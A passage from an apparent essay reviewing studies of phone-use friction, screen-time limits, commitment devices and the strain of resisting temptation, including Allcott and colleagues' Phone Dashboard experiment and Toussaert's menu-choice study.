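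The pop-up stopped people fastest, even though it went away at a tap while the vibration and the spots made scrolling less and less pleasant. If friction works by being a nuisance, the vibration and the spots should have done well. Half the time, people stopped scrolling within 7 seconds of seeing the pop-up, compared with 28 seconds for the vibration and 56 seconds for the spots. The difference between the pop-up and the spots was statistically significant, but the difference between the pop-up and the vibration was not after Meinhardt and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Nine-tenths of the spots appeared only in the last thirty seconds, so most people who saw spots had stopped long before the video became hard to see. They seem to have responded to a sign that they had been scrolling for a long time, since the spots were not yet much of a nuisance.

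People also liked the pop-up best. Meinhardt and colleagues combined ratings of felt control, satisfaction, usefulness, fit with the person's goals and lack of resentment into a score from 0 to 1. The pop-up averaged 0.48, the vibration 0.42 and the spots 0.39, and people felt more in control with the pop-up than with the other two. This is in tension with their conclusion that there is a trade-off between stopping people quickly and pleasing them. They base that conclusion partly on how ratings varied with the time people took to stop. Ratings of the pop-up were a point lower among those who scrolled on for about a minute after it appeared, while ratings of the spots held up for nearly three minutes. But people gave ratings only once they had stopped, so this compares different sessions and doesn't track how anyone's irritation changed during a session.

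The study had no sessions without an interruption, so it can't show how much scrolling any of the three interruptions prevented. Payment may also have skewed the results, because participants earned 50 pence for each questionnaire, and a questionnaire appeared when they stopped scrolling after an interruption. Meinhardt and colleagues worry that some people returned quickly to scrolling to trigger more questionnaires. But the payment may also have made people more willing to stop, particularly for the pop-up, which most clearly signalled that stopping would now earn them money.

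It is unclear who benefits most from a plain signal. People with low self-control stopped faster for the pop-up than for the vibration, while the two worked about equally well for people with high self-control. Impulsivity and low self-control were strongly correlated, yet the pop-up's speed advantage over the vibration was smaller among impulsive people. When Meinhardt and colleagues included participants who had not encountered all three interruptions, the self-control result held but the impulsivity results weakened.

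### Five seconds of one's own face

A better way to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of nuisance is to keep the wait the same and change what people see during it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Seeing Your Mindless Face*. In a laboratory in Seoul, they let 84 young adults watch YouTube Shorts on a phone for as long as they liked, up to thirty minutes, from a feed based on their own viewing history. After every twentieth clip, a different screen interrupted the videos for five seconds. One group saw themselves live through the front camera, another saw a selfie taken earlier, a third saw their own name, and the fourth saw a black screen, which Kim and colleagues had intended as the control.

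| Five-second interruption | Clips watched, on average | Wish to go on using the app (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 94 | 4.50 |
| Live camera | 61 | 4.55 |
| Black screen | 57 | 5.67 |
| Selfie | 54 | 4.02 |

The wait was the same length in every group, yet people who saw their name watched far more than the others, so lost time can't be the whole explanation. Someone who watched 57 clips was also interrupted only twice, for a total of ten seconds, which is very little compared with half an hour of entertainment.

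Kim and colleagues think people stopped because they became aware of themselves. Interviewees described a sudden return to reality when they saw their own vacant expressions, and most interviewees from the black-screen group said they had seen their faces dimly reflected in the glass. The questionnaire results don't support this explanation. Self-awareness scores hardly differed between the groups, although the number of clips watched did. All four interruptions may have made people equally self-aware, but then self-awareness can't explain why those who saw their names kept watching. One participant said the name looked like a YouTube advertisement, so perhaps people sat through it as they had learned to sit through advertisements.

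The selfie shows that friction can also work by being unpleasant. People who saw it watched the fewest clips, but they liked the app least and were least confident that they could control their viewing. Some said it embarrassed them. The black screen was about as effective and much better liked. The selfie seems to have shamed people into stopping, while the black screen seems to have let them notice what they were doing. A designer who looked only at the number of clips would miss this difference and have no reason to prefer either one.

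The groups were small, with logs from only 74 people, and no group watched without interruptions. A single session also can't show whether people would get used to a black screen as they get used to a wait.

### An experiment that would separate them

Together, the experiments suggest that friction works more by interrupting people than by being tedious, at least at the moment they meet the pause. The most effective part of one sec was a button that adds no effort, a pop-up stopped people sooner than growing irritation did, and waits of the same length had different effects. The evidence that people think much at that moment is weaker, since the message to deliberate failed and measured self-awareness did not change. *Boosting digital agency* reports that, in a later field study of 1,809 people, traits such as self-awareness and a disposition to reflect predicted how users' behaviour changed.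 That fits the idea that friction makes people think, but reflective people may differ from others in many ways. Tedium could still explain much of the fall in attempts over several weeks, because no experiment has separated the causes of that fall.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to make people wait without interrupting them. A few of the tools in Lyngs's inventory did something like this in 2018 by making distracting sites load slowly. A slow app takes as much of a user's time as a pause does, but without inviting her to decide whether to continue. Researchers could randomly assign each of her attempts to open the app to one of four versions, after telling her that they would cause some of the delays but not which ones.

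| What happens when she taps the icon | If tedium does the work | If the decision does the work |
|---|---|---|
| The app opens at once | Usual number of openings | Usual number of openings |
| The app loads ten seconds late | Fewer | About the usual number |
| Two buttons appear at once, to open or leave | About the usual number | Fewer |
| The buttons appear after ten seconds | About as many as with slow loading | About as many as with instant buttons |

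If openings fell most in the last version, the wait would be adding something to the decision, perhaps time to think. Varying the length of the wait would then help show how it works. If it works by being a nuisance, each added second should deter more people, but if it gives people time to notice what they are doing, most of the benefit should come in the first few seconds.

Researchers would also have to find out whether she thought about her decision before pressing a button. They could swap the buttons' positions and sizes at random, which should make little difference if she is choosing by what she thinks of opening the app, but a lot if she presses whatever is easiest. Later in the evening, they could remind her of a few of the day's attempts and ask what she had wanted and whether she was glad of how it turned out. In answering, she would sort the attempts into the rows of the first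 table. The pause would support her judgement if it mostly stopped the clips she regretted, but hinder it if it mostly stopped the recipes.

*Boosting digital agency* recommends that future research assign versions attempt by attempt, but that method would not explain why people reach for the app less often after a month. To explain that, researchers would have to keep each person on one version for several weeks, compare how quickly attempts fell, and continue counting attempts after switching the version off. If attempts had fallen only because people had to wait after tapping the icon, they should soon return to their old level, but a weakened habit should take longer to come back.

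## Whether people want limits and go on wanting them

Sugden doubts that many people want outside restraints on what they choose in the moment. Surveys can't settle this, because the woman with the video app can tell a researcher that she uses her phone too much without doing anything about it. A better test is to give people limits they are free to ignore, find out what they would give up to keep those limits, and check weeks later whether they are still in place.

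### Limits on two thousand phones

Allcott and colleagues ran a test like this from March to July 2020. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the subject. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their screen time, and answered four surveys three weeks apart. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average total of 153 minutes a day at the start.

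At the second survey, a randomly chosen 60% of participants were given the option to set daily limits on their apps. The researchers asked them what limits they would like on the six apps and encouraged them to set those limits, but didn't pay them to do so. Over the next 12 weeks, they used the six apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than participants without this option. The difference was still 19 minutes in the last week, so novelty can't explain much of it.

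The original paper emphasises that 78% of the people offered limits used them, while a June 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues gives 89%. The higher figure counts everyone who ever set a binding limit, meaning one that would have cut their use in the weeks before the experiment. The lower figure counts those who still had one in the final three weeks. About one in eight of the people who ever set a binding limit had therefore loosened or dropped it by then. Even 78% is far higher than the take-up of almost any other commitment device economists have studied. But a limit stays in force until the user changes it, so some people may have kept one that rarely got in their way without thinking about it again.

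Allcott and colleagues also measured how much people valued their limits. After three weeks of use, each person chose repeatedly between keeping the limits for three more weeks and giving them up for a payment. The payments ranged from $20 down to minus $1, which meant paying a dollar to remove the limits. A few participants, chosen at random, got what they had picked, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. On average, people would forgo $4.20 to keep the limits, or 20 cents a day. One in five would forgo more than $10, but about two in five would forgo nothing.

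People were slightly naive about their future use. Participants without limits saw their recent average time on the six apps, then predicted their future use, with a small reward for accuracy. They guessed about six minutes a day too low, an error of 4%. They made much the same mistake on later surveys, although their use hardly changed during the experiment and should have been easy to predict.

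People with limits spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps and, by their own estimate, four more minutes using the six apps on other devices. If both figures are right, they spent only about six of the 22 minutes away from screens. That would disappoint someone who wanted to put her phone away, but perhaps not someone who wanted to swap Facebook for podcasts. People with limits did report losing less sleep to their phones and using them less mindlessly, and more of them thought their phones improved their lives. Their overall well-being rose too little for Allcott and colleagues to rule out chance.

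These results may overstate how many people want limits. The surveys led participants through setting them, and Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering the feature would have had less effect. Only 5% of the people who joined were already using an app to restrict their phones. Many people therefore seem willing to adopt a limit when prompted, though few had sought one on their own. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, when most participants had more free time than usual, and before short videos had spread across the main platforms.

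### What the temptation term measures

To estimate how much of this use people would reject in advance, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which a single number, γ, represents temptation. When a person thinks about tomorrow, she values an amount of use x at u(x). When tomorrow comes, she chooses as if it were worth

u(x) + γx.

If γ is zero, she does what she planned. If it is positive, she uses the apps more than she would have chosen beforehand.

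A second treatment made it possible to express γ in dollars. For three weeks, a random quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They cut 56 minutes a day, which implies that a price of about $2.68 an hour would remove a full hour. The limits had cut use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks, as much as a price of $1.09 an hour would. If the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else, γ is $1.09 an hour.

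The payments also showed that app use is habit-forming. After the payments stopped, people who had been paid still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three. In the model, an extra minute a day in one three-week period adds about a third of a minute in the next and a tenth in the one after. Temptation therefore raises use directly and then again through habit, which turns the 24 minutes into 48 once the habit has fully built up. From this, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use.

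Allcott and colleagues measured the 16% but projected the 31%, and their data fit the projection imperfectly. If a weaker habit made the apps easier to leave, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank a little. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that people's motivation may have faded or that habits may respond differently to limits than to prices. The model's estimates also vary widely around the average, with self-control problems adding less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

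The model also gives a dollar estimate of the harm from this excess use. The first excess minute is worth almost as much to the user as whatever else she would have done, while the last is worth less by $1.09 an hour. The average shortfall is half that, so 24 minutes of excess use leave her worse off by about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks.

This figure leaves out strain, because γ affects what a person chooses but is not itself something she suffers. The table shows how much worse off the student with the essay is with the feed open than with it blocked, first counting only what he loses by scrolling and then using Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, which also counts strain.

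| Feed's pull | What he does | Loss from excess use alone | Loss with strain included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Works | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Works | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | Scrolls | 6 | 6 |

Someone who struggles every evening to resist an app, and succeeds, therefore adds nothing to the $4.62. This omission matters most for people like the woman on Wednesday, who put the phone down on time but lay awake wanting it.

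Allcott and colleagues point out that $4.62 is close to the $4.20 people would give up for the limits. Strain may still matter despite this match, because the $4.20 could include relief from strain that is offset by the nuisance of the limits or by people underestimating their lapses. The $4.62 is also uncertain. Other ways of estimating γ gave values between about $1 and $3, and doubling γ would quadruple the loss to about $18, because a larger γ means both more excess minutes and a greater loss on the last of them.

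### Five versions of the same limit

Phone Dashboard warned users five minutes and one minute before an app's time ran out, then closed the app. Allcott and colleagues varied how firm the limits were by randomly assigning the people who had them to five groups of roughly 230. One group could "snooze" a limit and get more time immediately. Three groups got more time only after a wait, which was two, five or twenty minutes depending on the group, and the fifth could not snooze at all. Anyone could switch the limits off permanently, and about 4% did.

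These five versions range from a limit users can override, through friction, to something close to a hard block. Allcott and colleagues wrote in the plan they registered in May 2020 that they aimed to restrain people's later behaviour while leaving them some flexibility. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so a user annoyed by her limit at ten on Tuesday night could relax Wednesday's limit but had to snooze to get more time that night.

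In the three groups with a wait, users who wanted more time chose how many minutes to add and then waited to receive them. Unlike Pause Point, Phone Dashboard put the decision before the delay, which is the order that helps against present bias.

The 22-minute figure averages all five groups, so it can't show which version worked best. Allcott and colleagues are comparing the versions in a paper with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer that was still forthcoming in June 2026.

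The group with no wait still saw a message and had to decide whether to continue, so if they cut their use as much as the two-minute group did, the interruption alone would be enough to explain the reduction. If a two-minute wait cut use more than no wait did, but no more than a twenty-minute wait did, temptation probably fades within a couple of minutes. If each longer wait cut use further, temptation might fade slowly, or people might simply dislike waiting. Minutes of use can't separate those two explanations, but people's willingness to pay to keep the wait might help. If a twenty-minute wait reduces use the most but few people would pay to keep it, it looks more like a nuisance than a help.

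### Buying restraint by mistake

A person's willingness to adopt a limit is weaker evidence that she needs one than it appears. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera and colleagues offered gym members contracts to go more often. About half of those who accepted also accepted a contract to go less often. A self-control problem probably wouldn't make someone want both. Some people probably misjudged what an unfamiliar contract was worth to them, and others may have agreed because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

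Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why this worry applies less to their limits. First, their participants lived with the limits for 12 weeks rather than accepting an unfamiliar contract once. Second, the bonus for using their phones less provided a separate measure. People who expect to lack self-control should value that bonus at more than the cash they expect to earn from it, and participants did. Third, the people who used the limits most also tended to report more trouble with their phones, whereas Carrera and colleagues had found no strong link of this kind. The third reason is the most persuasive, because random errors would not correlate with people's other answers. But a wish to please the researchers could produce the same link, since someone who wants to look conscientious could both report a problem and set a strict limit.

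People can also be too pessimistic about their self-control. *Pessimism and Overcommitment* (Ek and Samahita, 2022) cites a study in which people who already went to the gym often were more likely to want a commitment to go. Ek and Samahita ran an online experiment with 409 Americans to test whether people pay for restraint they don't need.

Participants copied rows of blurry Greek letters for 15 minutes, at 50 cents a row. In a second round, a video started playing before each row, and ten YouTube thumbnails appeared under the row. Beforehand, participants could offer up to a dollar to have the videos removed. Only one of the two rounds counted for payment, so someone who expected to copy two fewer rows with the videos there should have offered 50 cents, or more if she also expected ignoring them to be unpleasant. A higher offer raised the chance that the videos would be removed, but never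 above one in two. As a result, 383 people faced the videos, including many who had offered to pay.

Forty percent offered something, on average 27 cents. Among the people who faced the videos, 19% had offered more than the videos cost them in earnings and 48% had offered less. Ek and Samahita also compared people's forecasts with their results and asked whether ignoring the videos had been easier or harder than they expected. By that measure, at least 17% had overestimated their need and 24% had underestimated it. In total, people lost nearly five times as much money from too little commitment as from too much.

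The ranking of the two errors depends on a correction for practice. Everyone improved with practice, so Ek and Samahita adjusted for it using the 26 people whose videos had been removed. Without that adjustment, the ranking reverses, with 29% offering too much and 16% too little. Even with it, the videos reduced the average person's output by only about a fifth of a row, worth five or six cents, and the average offer was seven or eight cents, so people were roughly right as a group. Chance could also explain many of the apparent mistakes in both directions, because anyone who happened to do worse in the second round counts as having offered too little, even if her offer was sensible when she made it. The total money lost also leaves out strain, and including it would make too little commitment look worse and too much look better.

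Ek and Samahita describe another experiment, by Marotta and Acquisti, which suggests that people may leave useful restraints unused. Workers who had to use an app that blocked certain social media sites became more productive and earned more. When the app was optional, only a minority used it, and Marotta and Acquisti found no effect. This fits the idea that people underestimate how much they need limits. But workers may also have decided that a few extra dollars weren't worth giving up the blocked sites, which isn't a mistake if we trust the choices people make in the moment.

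### How settings weaken

Even people who were right to want a limit may not keep it. In *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021), Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein studied the logs of more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a tool that helps people spend less time online. Users typically started with demanding interventions and moved to easier ones over time. Yet many expected to return to the harder ones soon. When HabitLab offered to save their easier setting, they repeatedly declined and chose to be asked again on their next visit.

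This looks like naivety about one's own settings. The user gives in today, treats it as an exception, and expects to be stricter tomorrow, when she will face the same choice. But she may also be sensibly moving to an easier setting because she found the harder one too severe, and declining to save a preference keeps her options open with little downside. Her repeated postponement is evidence against her forecast of what she will do, but it doesn't show that the stricter setting was right for her.

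A prompt can bring some people back to a self-control tool for a while. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* reports an experiment with the 252 users of Detox, an iPhone app, whose reminders about long sessions were off or set too high to appear. The app showed a random 138 of them a prompt suggesting a new setting, a one-minute block after ten minutes of unbroken use, and 46% accepted. The other 114 saw no prompt.

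On an average day in the week before the prompt, a reminder took effect for 30% of the people who later accepted, and in the week after, for 59%. Over the same period, the share in the group without a prompt fell from 39% to 31%. The researchers credit the prompt with a gain of 36 percentage points, but this compares people who chose to accept with everyone in the other group, whether or not they would have accepted. Among everyone who saw the prompt, including those who declined, the share rose from about 28% to 36%. That is a gain of about 16 points relative to the other group, partly because the other group happened to start higher.

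The gain began to fade two weeks after the prompt, and after about a month the people who had accepted were level with the group that had seen no prompt. The researchers conclude that a single prompt can't sustain a change in behaviour. But they counted how often the reminders took effect, not how long people spent on their phones. A reminder takes effect only when someone scrolls past her limit, so the count falls whether she raises the limit or learns to stop before reaching it.

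People's complaints about their own phone use did not predict who would accept. When they installed Detox, those who accepted and those who declined had reported similar goals for screen time and similar regret about scrolling. They differed more in their behavior, as those who accepted had already set limits about a fifth shorter and less often chose "Chill" as their goal for the day. A user who regrets her scrolling doesn't necessarily want her phone to stop her, though with only 138 people, the researchers could have missed a modest link between regret and acceptance.

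### What an override means

People can also keep a limit and override it regularly. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the limits would have cut people's earlier use by 53 minutes a day if they had always obeyed them. Use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes a day, mainly because people snoozed the limits. Most still kept their limits to the end of the experiment, and on average people were willing to give up money to have them for longer.

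An override may be a lapse, a change of mind or a sign that the limit was badly set. On Tuesday, the woman taps to continue because the clips are in front of her, and regrets it in the morning. On Thursday, she continues because her early shift has been cancelled. Or thirty minutes may have been the wrong limit from the start, perhaps because she forgot on Sunday that she also talks to her sister in the app. The phone records the same tap in all three cases, but the best response to each is different.

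| Reason for the override | How she sees it the next day | What she would want from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Wishes she had stopped | A longer wait before extra time |
| Changed mind | Glad she went on | An easy extension for that evening |
| Badly set limit | Glad, and not for the first time | A higher limit, or one that leaves messages out |

What she does about the next day's limit may show whether she still wants it. In Phone Dashboard, a user who wanted more time that night had to snooze the limit, while a user who thought it was wrong could change it from the next day. If the woman snoozes on Tuesday but leaves Wednesday's limit at thirty minutes, she probably still wants the limit. If she raises it to forty-five on a calm Sunday, thirty was probably too low. But the users Kovacs and colleagues studied also kept a strict intention while acting on an easier one, so a limit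 she leaves at thirty and overrides every night could be a sincere plan, a hope she no longer acts on or a setting she has forgotten.

How often someone overrides a limit doesn't by itself show whether the limit suits her. One override a month is more likely to be a response to something unusual than one every night. But nightly overrides could come from someone who badly needs a firmer limit or from someone whose limit is far too low, and a tool that responded by tightening the limit would help the first person but annoy the second. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask the user the next afternoon, when she isn't watching clips, whether she is glad she went on and what limit she would choose now. Her answer could be wrong, since she might feel guilty about an evening that did her no harm, but it would give the tool more to go on than the override alone. A company that used overrides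 to train its software would face the same ambiguity.

A limit can also be wrong even if no one overrides it. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, a newsletter article, describes an experiment in which people chose a limit of three or four minutes, chose one of 10 to 40 seconds, or had none. People with the low limits spent less time than those without a limit. The article warns that generous limits may have the opposite effect, because people tend to start from the most time they would be willing to spend. If the woman allows herself two hours and comes to feel entitled to them, she will never see the notice, and her phone will show that she kept to her limit every night.

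## Whether the strain of resisting is a cost, a benefit or both

Allcott and colleagues' estimate of the harm from excess use leaves out evenings like the woman's Wednesday. If resisting is only unpleasant, their estimate is too low. If it also makes her proud of herself, or better at stopping next time, the strain may be worth bearing, and she could lose those benefits by blocking the app. Economists have tried to put a price on the strain, while psychologists have asked people how temptation feels and tested whether practice makes it easier to resist.

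### Paying to avoid a temptation one would resist

Someone may want a temptation removed only because they expect to give in to it. To isolate the strain of resisting, a researcher has to find people who would rather not face a temptation even though they expect to resist it, and who then do resist it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for such people among 120 participants in a laboratory at New York University.

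Participants wrote down the strangest thing that had ever happened to them, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. They then spent 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. Five times, a prompt asked for the last number they had seen, and each correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the winning story gave up the pay for one prompt. Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, the story for certain, and a free choice during the task. Toussaert also asked how much money or how many extra minutes of work they would give to get a menu they had ranked higher.

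| Ranking, best first | Share by ranking alone | Share after counting what they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| No story, free choice, story | 36% | 23% |
| No story and free choice equal, then story | 9% | 30% |
| Free choice, no story, story | 21% | 11% |
| No story, story, free choice | 7% | 8% |
| No story, then free choice and story equal | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The 43 people in the first row fit Gul and Pesendorfer's account of strain. They preferred no story to a free choice, but preferred a free choice to having to read the story, which makes sense if they expected to resist. All but one of them guessed that someone with the same ranking would leave the story alone. Toussaert gave many participants the free choice regardless of what they had ranked first. Of the 43, 27 faced that choice and only one read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who faced it. Between a quarter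 and a third of the participants therefore wanted protection from a temptation they would almost certainly have resisted. Only 2.5% gave the ranking in the last row, which present bias predicts for someone who is sure she would give in.

Some of the 43 may still have feared a small chance of giving in, but those with more doubts didn't offer more to remove the choice, as they should have if that fear was the motive. People who were interested in the story would pay about 20 cents on average, and the rest about 7. This supports the idea that they wanted to avoid the strain of resisting. However, Toussaert estimated that these people stood to lose, on average, close to the 14 cents they would pay if they gave in, so fear of losing money could explain the size of the payments, even if it doesn't explain why interested people offered more.

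The strain of resisting may also have distracted participants. Of those with no access to the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who had the choice. After Toussaert adjusted for differences in their preferences, the gap was still 19 percentage points but only marginally significant. If the effect is real, an open feed could make the student's essay worse even on evenings when he never looks at the feed.

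Toussaert applies the same reasoning to smoking bans, which may help former smokers who would not have smoked anyway. A cigarette tax does not help them, because they never buy cigarettes.

### What dieters bid

Raio and Glimcher (2021), in *Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans*, measured how much people would pay to avoid a temptation. They gave hungry dieters $10 and asked for the most they would pay to swap a very tempting food for a less tempting one for half an hour. The dieters bid once before the very tempting food arrived and then every few minutes while it was in the room. Each bid had a 2% chance of entering a real auction, so the dieters had a reason to bid honestly. If no bid went to auction, the dieter spent a final half-hour with the very tempting food.

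Four groups, each with just over thirty dieters, went through this under different conditions. Some would lose a $15 bonus if they ate the food, and some first held a forearm in ice water for three minutes, a standard way to cause stress.

| Condition | Average bid | Share who ate the food |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1.57 | 22% |
| $15 penalty | $2.85 | 0% |
| Ice water | $3.38 | 23% |
| Ice water and $15 penalty | $2.74 | 0% |

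Stress more than doubled the average bid, which fits Fudenberg and Levine's assumption that resisting takes more effort on a bad day. Raio and Glimcher treat this finding as tentative. The ice water did not raise cortisol, a stress hormone, in the group that also faced the penalty, and that group's bids were no higher than with the penalty alone.

The effect of the penalty is harder to interpret. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, strain depends on how strongly the food attracts the dieter, not on what eating it would cost her. A penalty should therefore not change the bid of someone who would have resisted anyway. It could raise the bids of those who would otherwise have eaten, since they now have to resist. But dieters may also have bid more as insurance. One who saw a one-in-twelve chance of giving in would pay about $1.25 to avoid risking $15, which is nearly the whole increase. The bids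 probably reflect both strain and fear of a lapse, and Toussaert's questions about expectations help to separate the two.

Another group of dieters, bidding in advance, offered an average of $1.16 to avoid a food that hardly tempted them, $2.99 for a moderately tempting one and $4.96 for a very tempting one. They offered more the longer they would have to sit with the food. Bids should rise this way if they measure strain. But more than a dollar seems a lot to avoid a food with little appeal, so part of each bid may have come from the dieters having just been given $10 and asked to bid.

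Dieters also couldn't bid less than zero, so the auction could detect a cost of resisting but not a benefit. A dieter who would have enjoyed proving that she could leave the food alone would have bid zero, the same as one who didn't care either way.

### How temptation feels from day to day

Laboratory temptations are short and unusual, so psychologists have also questioned people in daily life. Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, had 205 adults carry beepers for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. They separated four steps that a usage report combines: wanting something, feeling that it conflicts with a goal, trying to resist, and acting on the desire or not. Most desires did not conflict with a goal. When one did, people tended to resist it, with uneven success.

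In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation* summarises this research as showing that people feel desires during about half of their waking time, a third of those desires conflict with a goal, and people fail to suppress about one in six of the conflicting desires. Conflict was about twice as common in Delaney and Lades's study, perhaps because people looking back on the previous day most easily remember the desires that bothered them.

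Resisting temptation is also only one kind of self-control problem. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* analyses 41,461 reports, in which people were struggling to start something 17.6% of the time, to keep going 9.2% of the time and to resist a temptation 7.1% of the time. Food made up 43% of the temptations and media 14%, so a media temptation appeared in about one report in a hundred. This may be an undercount, since brief urges to check a phone could easily fall between two prompts. Still, the most common struggle was getting started, most often on studying, and blocking a feed does not by itself make a student start work.

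*Foods, Sex, and Drugs*, a handbook chapter on desire and well-being, concludes that acting on an unproblematic desire usually makes people feel better, but a desire that conflicts with a goal can be unpleasant merely to have. Wenzel cites studies in which thoughts of neglected obligations spoiled people's enjoyment, and others, including one by Hofmann, in which people felt guilty after giving in. The woman may therefore suffer both on Tuesday, when she watches with a bad conscience, and on Wednesday, when she lies awake. A block could spare her both, but so could giving up the thirty-minute rule, because without a goal there is no conflict. On Thursday, when she no longer minded staying up, the same clips caused her no trouble.

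Pride might make up for some of the strain on evenings when she holds out. Wenzel's mood measures covered happiness, guilt and regret, among other feelings, but not pride, so they can't show how much of the strain it makes up for.

### Why people with good self-control resist less

According to Wenzel, the beeper study supported the prediction that people with high self-control arrange their lives around good habits and so seldom have to resist. People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, but they were not necessarily better at resisting a desire in the moment. Hofmann and colleagues had compared this prediction with another, that people with high self-control resist often and succeed, as would be expected if resisting made people good at self-control.

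Wenzel confirmed the pattern by reanalysing four sets of daily-life data, with 559 people and 32,049 reports. People with high self-control had weaker conflicts. They were also more selective about giving in, acting on their desires especially when little stood in the way. Wenzel calls this strategic indulgence, citing high-achieving students who go to college sports events as often as others do but study more on days without a game. Both tendencies were associated with better mood, and together they may help explain an earlier finding by Hofmann and colleagues that people with high self-control are happier. But Wenzel measured conflict, behaviour and mood at the same time, so good moods may also have made conflicts feel milder.

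The weaker conflicts may have several causes. People with high self-control may stay away from temptation, although Wenzel describes the evidence for this as mixed. They may also feel less attracted to it. In experiments that tracked computer mouse movements while people chose, those with high self-control veered less towards the tempting option and settled the conflict sooner. Finally, they may feel less reluctant to do their duties. *Don't Mind If I Do* reports three studies in which this was true of studying, exercising and eating healthily, and the lower reluctance partly explained why they did these things more.

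If self-controlled people are happier because they seldom meet temptation, the woman could get some of the same benefit by blocking the app. If they are happier because clips don't attract them much, blocking the app would free her evenings but wouldn't change her tastes, and she might spend the time missing it. None of these explanations suggests that she would be happier if she resisted more often.

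### When effort adds value

*The Effort Paradox* (2018), by the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola, gathers evidence that effort can add value even though people usually try to avoid it. Mountaineers choose climbs because they are hard. People rewarded for working hard may later find hard work less unpleasant, which psychologists call learned industriousness. People also value objects more when they have worked on them. In an experiment by Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely, people who had assembled a plain IKEA box offered 63% more for it than people who received one already assembled.

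This evidence applies only partly to resisting temptation. A mountaineer seeks out a hard climb, while the woman downloaded an app to watch videos and would be glad if it were easier to put down. That difference may not be decisive, because the people who assembled the boxes hadn't sought out that work either. A bigger problem is that the extra value attached to the finished box, and the woman produces nothing when she spends an evening not watching clips. The student does produce an essay, and he might value it more for having written it with the feed open, but the essay would be no better for that.

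In further experiments, the extra value disappeared when people failed to finish building or had to take apart what they had made. If the same is true of temptation, a person who resists for an hour and then gives in feels the strain without gaining that value. Effort would then add the most value for people who nearly always resist, who are also the people who least need a blocker.

Strain can be unpleasant at the time and still seem worthwhile later. Raio and Glimcher asked for bids before and during the temptation, whereas the IKEA experiment measured value after the work was done. A person might offer to pay to avoid an evening of resisting, yet feel satisfied after getting through it. If that satisfaction outweighed the strain, people should become less willing to pay to avoid resisting as they gain experience of it. Dieters who had been on their diets longer did bid slightly less. They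 may have learned to like resisting or stopped wanting the food, or people who find dieting hard may have already given up.

Toussaert's rankings give some idea of whether people would keep a temptation in order to resist it. The third row of the table shows 25 people who liked a free choice best, although they preferred not reading the story to reading it. Of these, 22 guessed that someone like them would leave the story alone, and 19 of the 21 who got the choice did so. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, nobody should want an option like that. These people may have wanted to test themselves, but they might instead have liked having a choice for its own sake, or wanted the story in reserve in case the task became unbearable. After Toussaert took account of what people would pay, the group shrank to 13, five of whom expected someone like them to read the story. Those five, at least, probably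 wanted the option because they might read the story, not because they wanted to resist it.

The researcher could separate these motives by asking each person whether she would still want the choice if she knew she would never read the story. Someone who was keeping the story in reserve would no longer have a reason to want the choice, while someone who values resisting might still want it. But she might lose interest too, because resisting would prove nothing about her if success were certain. In a phone study, researchers could offer to hide the feed from people who say they always stop on time, then ask those who refuse whether they wanted to keep practising or just thought they might need the feed.

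### Whether self-control tires with use

If willpower is like a muscle, as Holton suggests, it should tire with use and grow stronger with exercise. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues had hungry students sit near freshly baked cookies and told some to eat only radishes. Those students later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who had been allowed the cookies lasted about 19. The researchers concluded that resisting the cookies had used up a limited resource, an effect they called ego depletion.

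Large replications have not supported ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while afterward. In 2016, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported a test in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, which found an average effect close to zero. Defenders objected that the task had not required enough self-control. Kathleen Vohs, who had helped develop the theory, then led a test in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants and different tasks. That study, published in 2021, also found an effect close to zero.

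Evidence from daily life had seemed to support the theory. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) found that the more often and more recently people had resisted desires, the less likely they were to succeed in resisting another later that day. But a hard day could explain both. Someone who has slept badly may face more temptations to resist and also give in to more of them, without one causing the other.

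Raio and Glimcher's dieters also showed no general sign of tiring. Their average bid was $1.47 before the food arrived and $1.58 afterwards, a difference that chance could explain, and the average did not climb over half an hour. Some people's bids rose and others' fell. The dieters knew when the session would end, which may have made it easier to resist, whereas a feed has no natural end.

The replications weaken the argument, based on Fudenberg and Levine's revised model, that blocking an app in the afternoon saves self-control for the evening. But resisting the app would still be a strain in the afternoon, even if it didn't reduce self-control that evening. Toussaert's participants wanted to avoid a single temptation during one task, regardless of any effect on their willpower later.

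### Whether practice makes resisting easier

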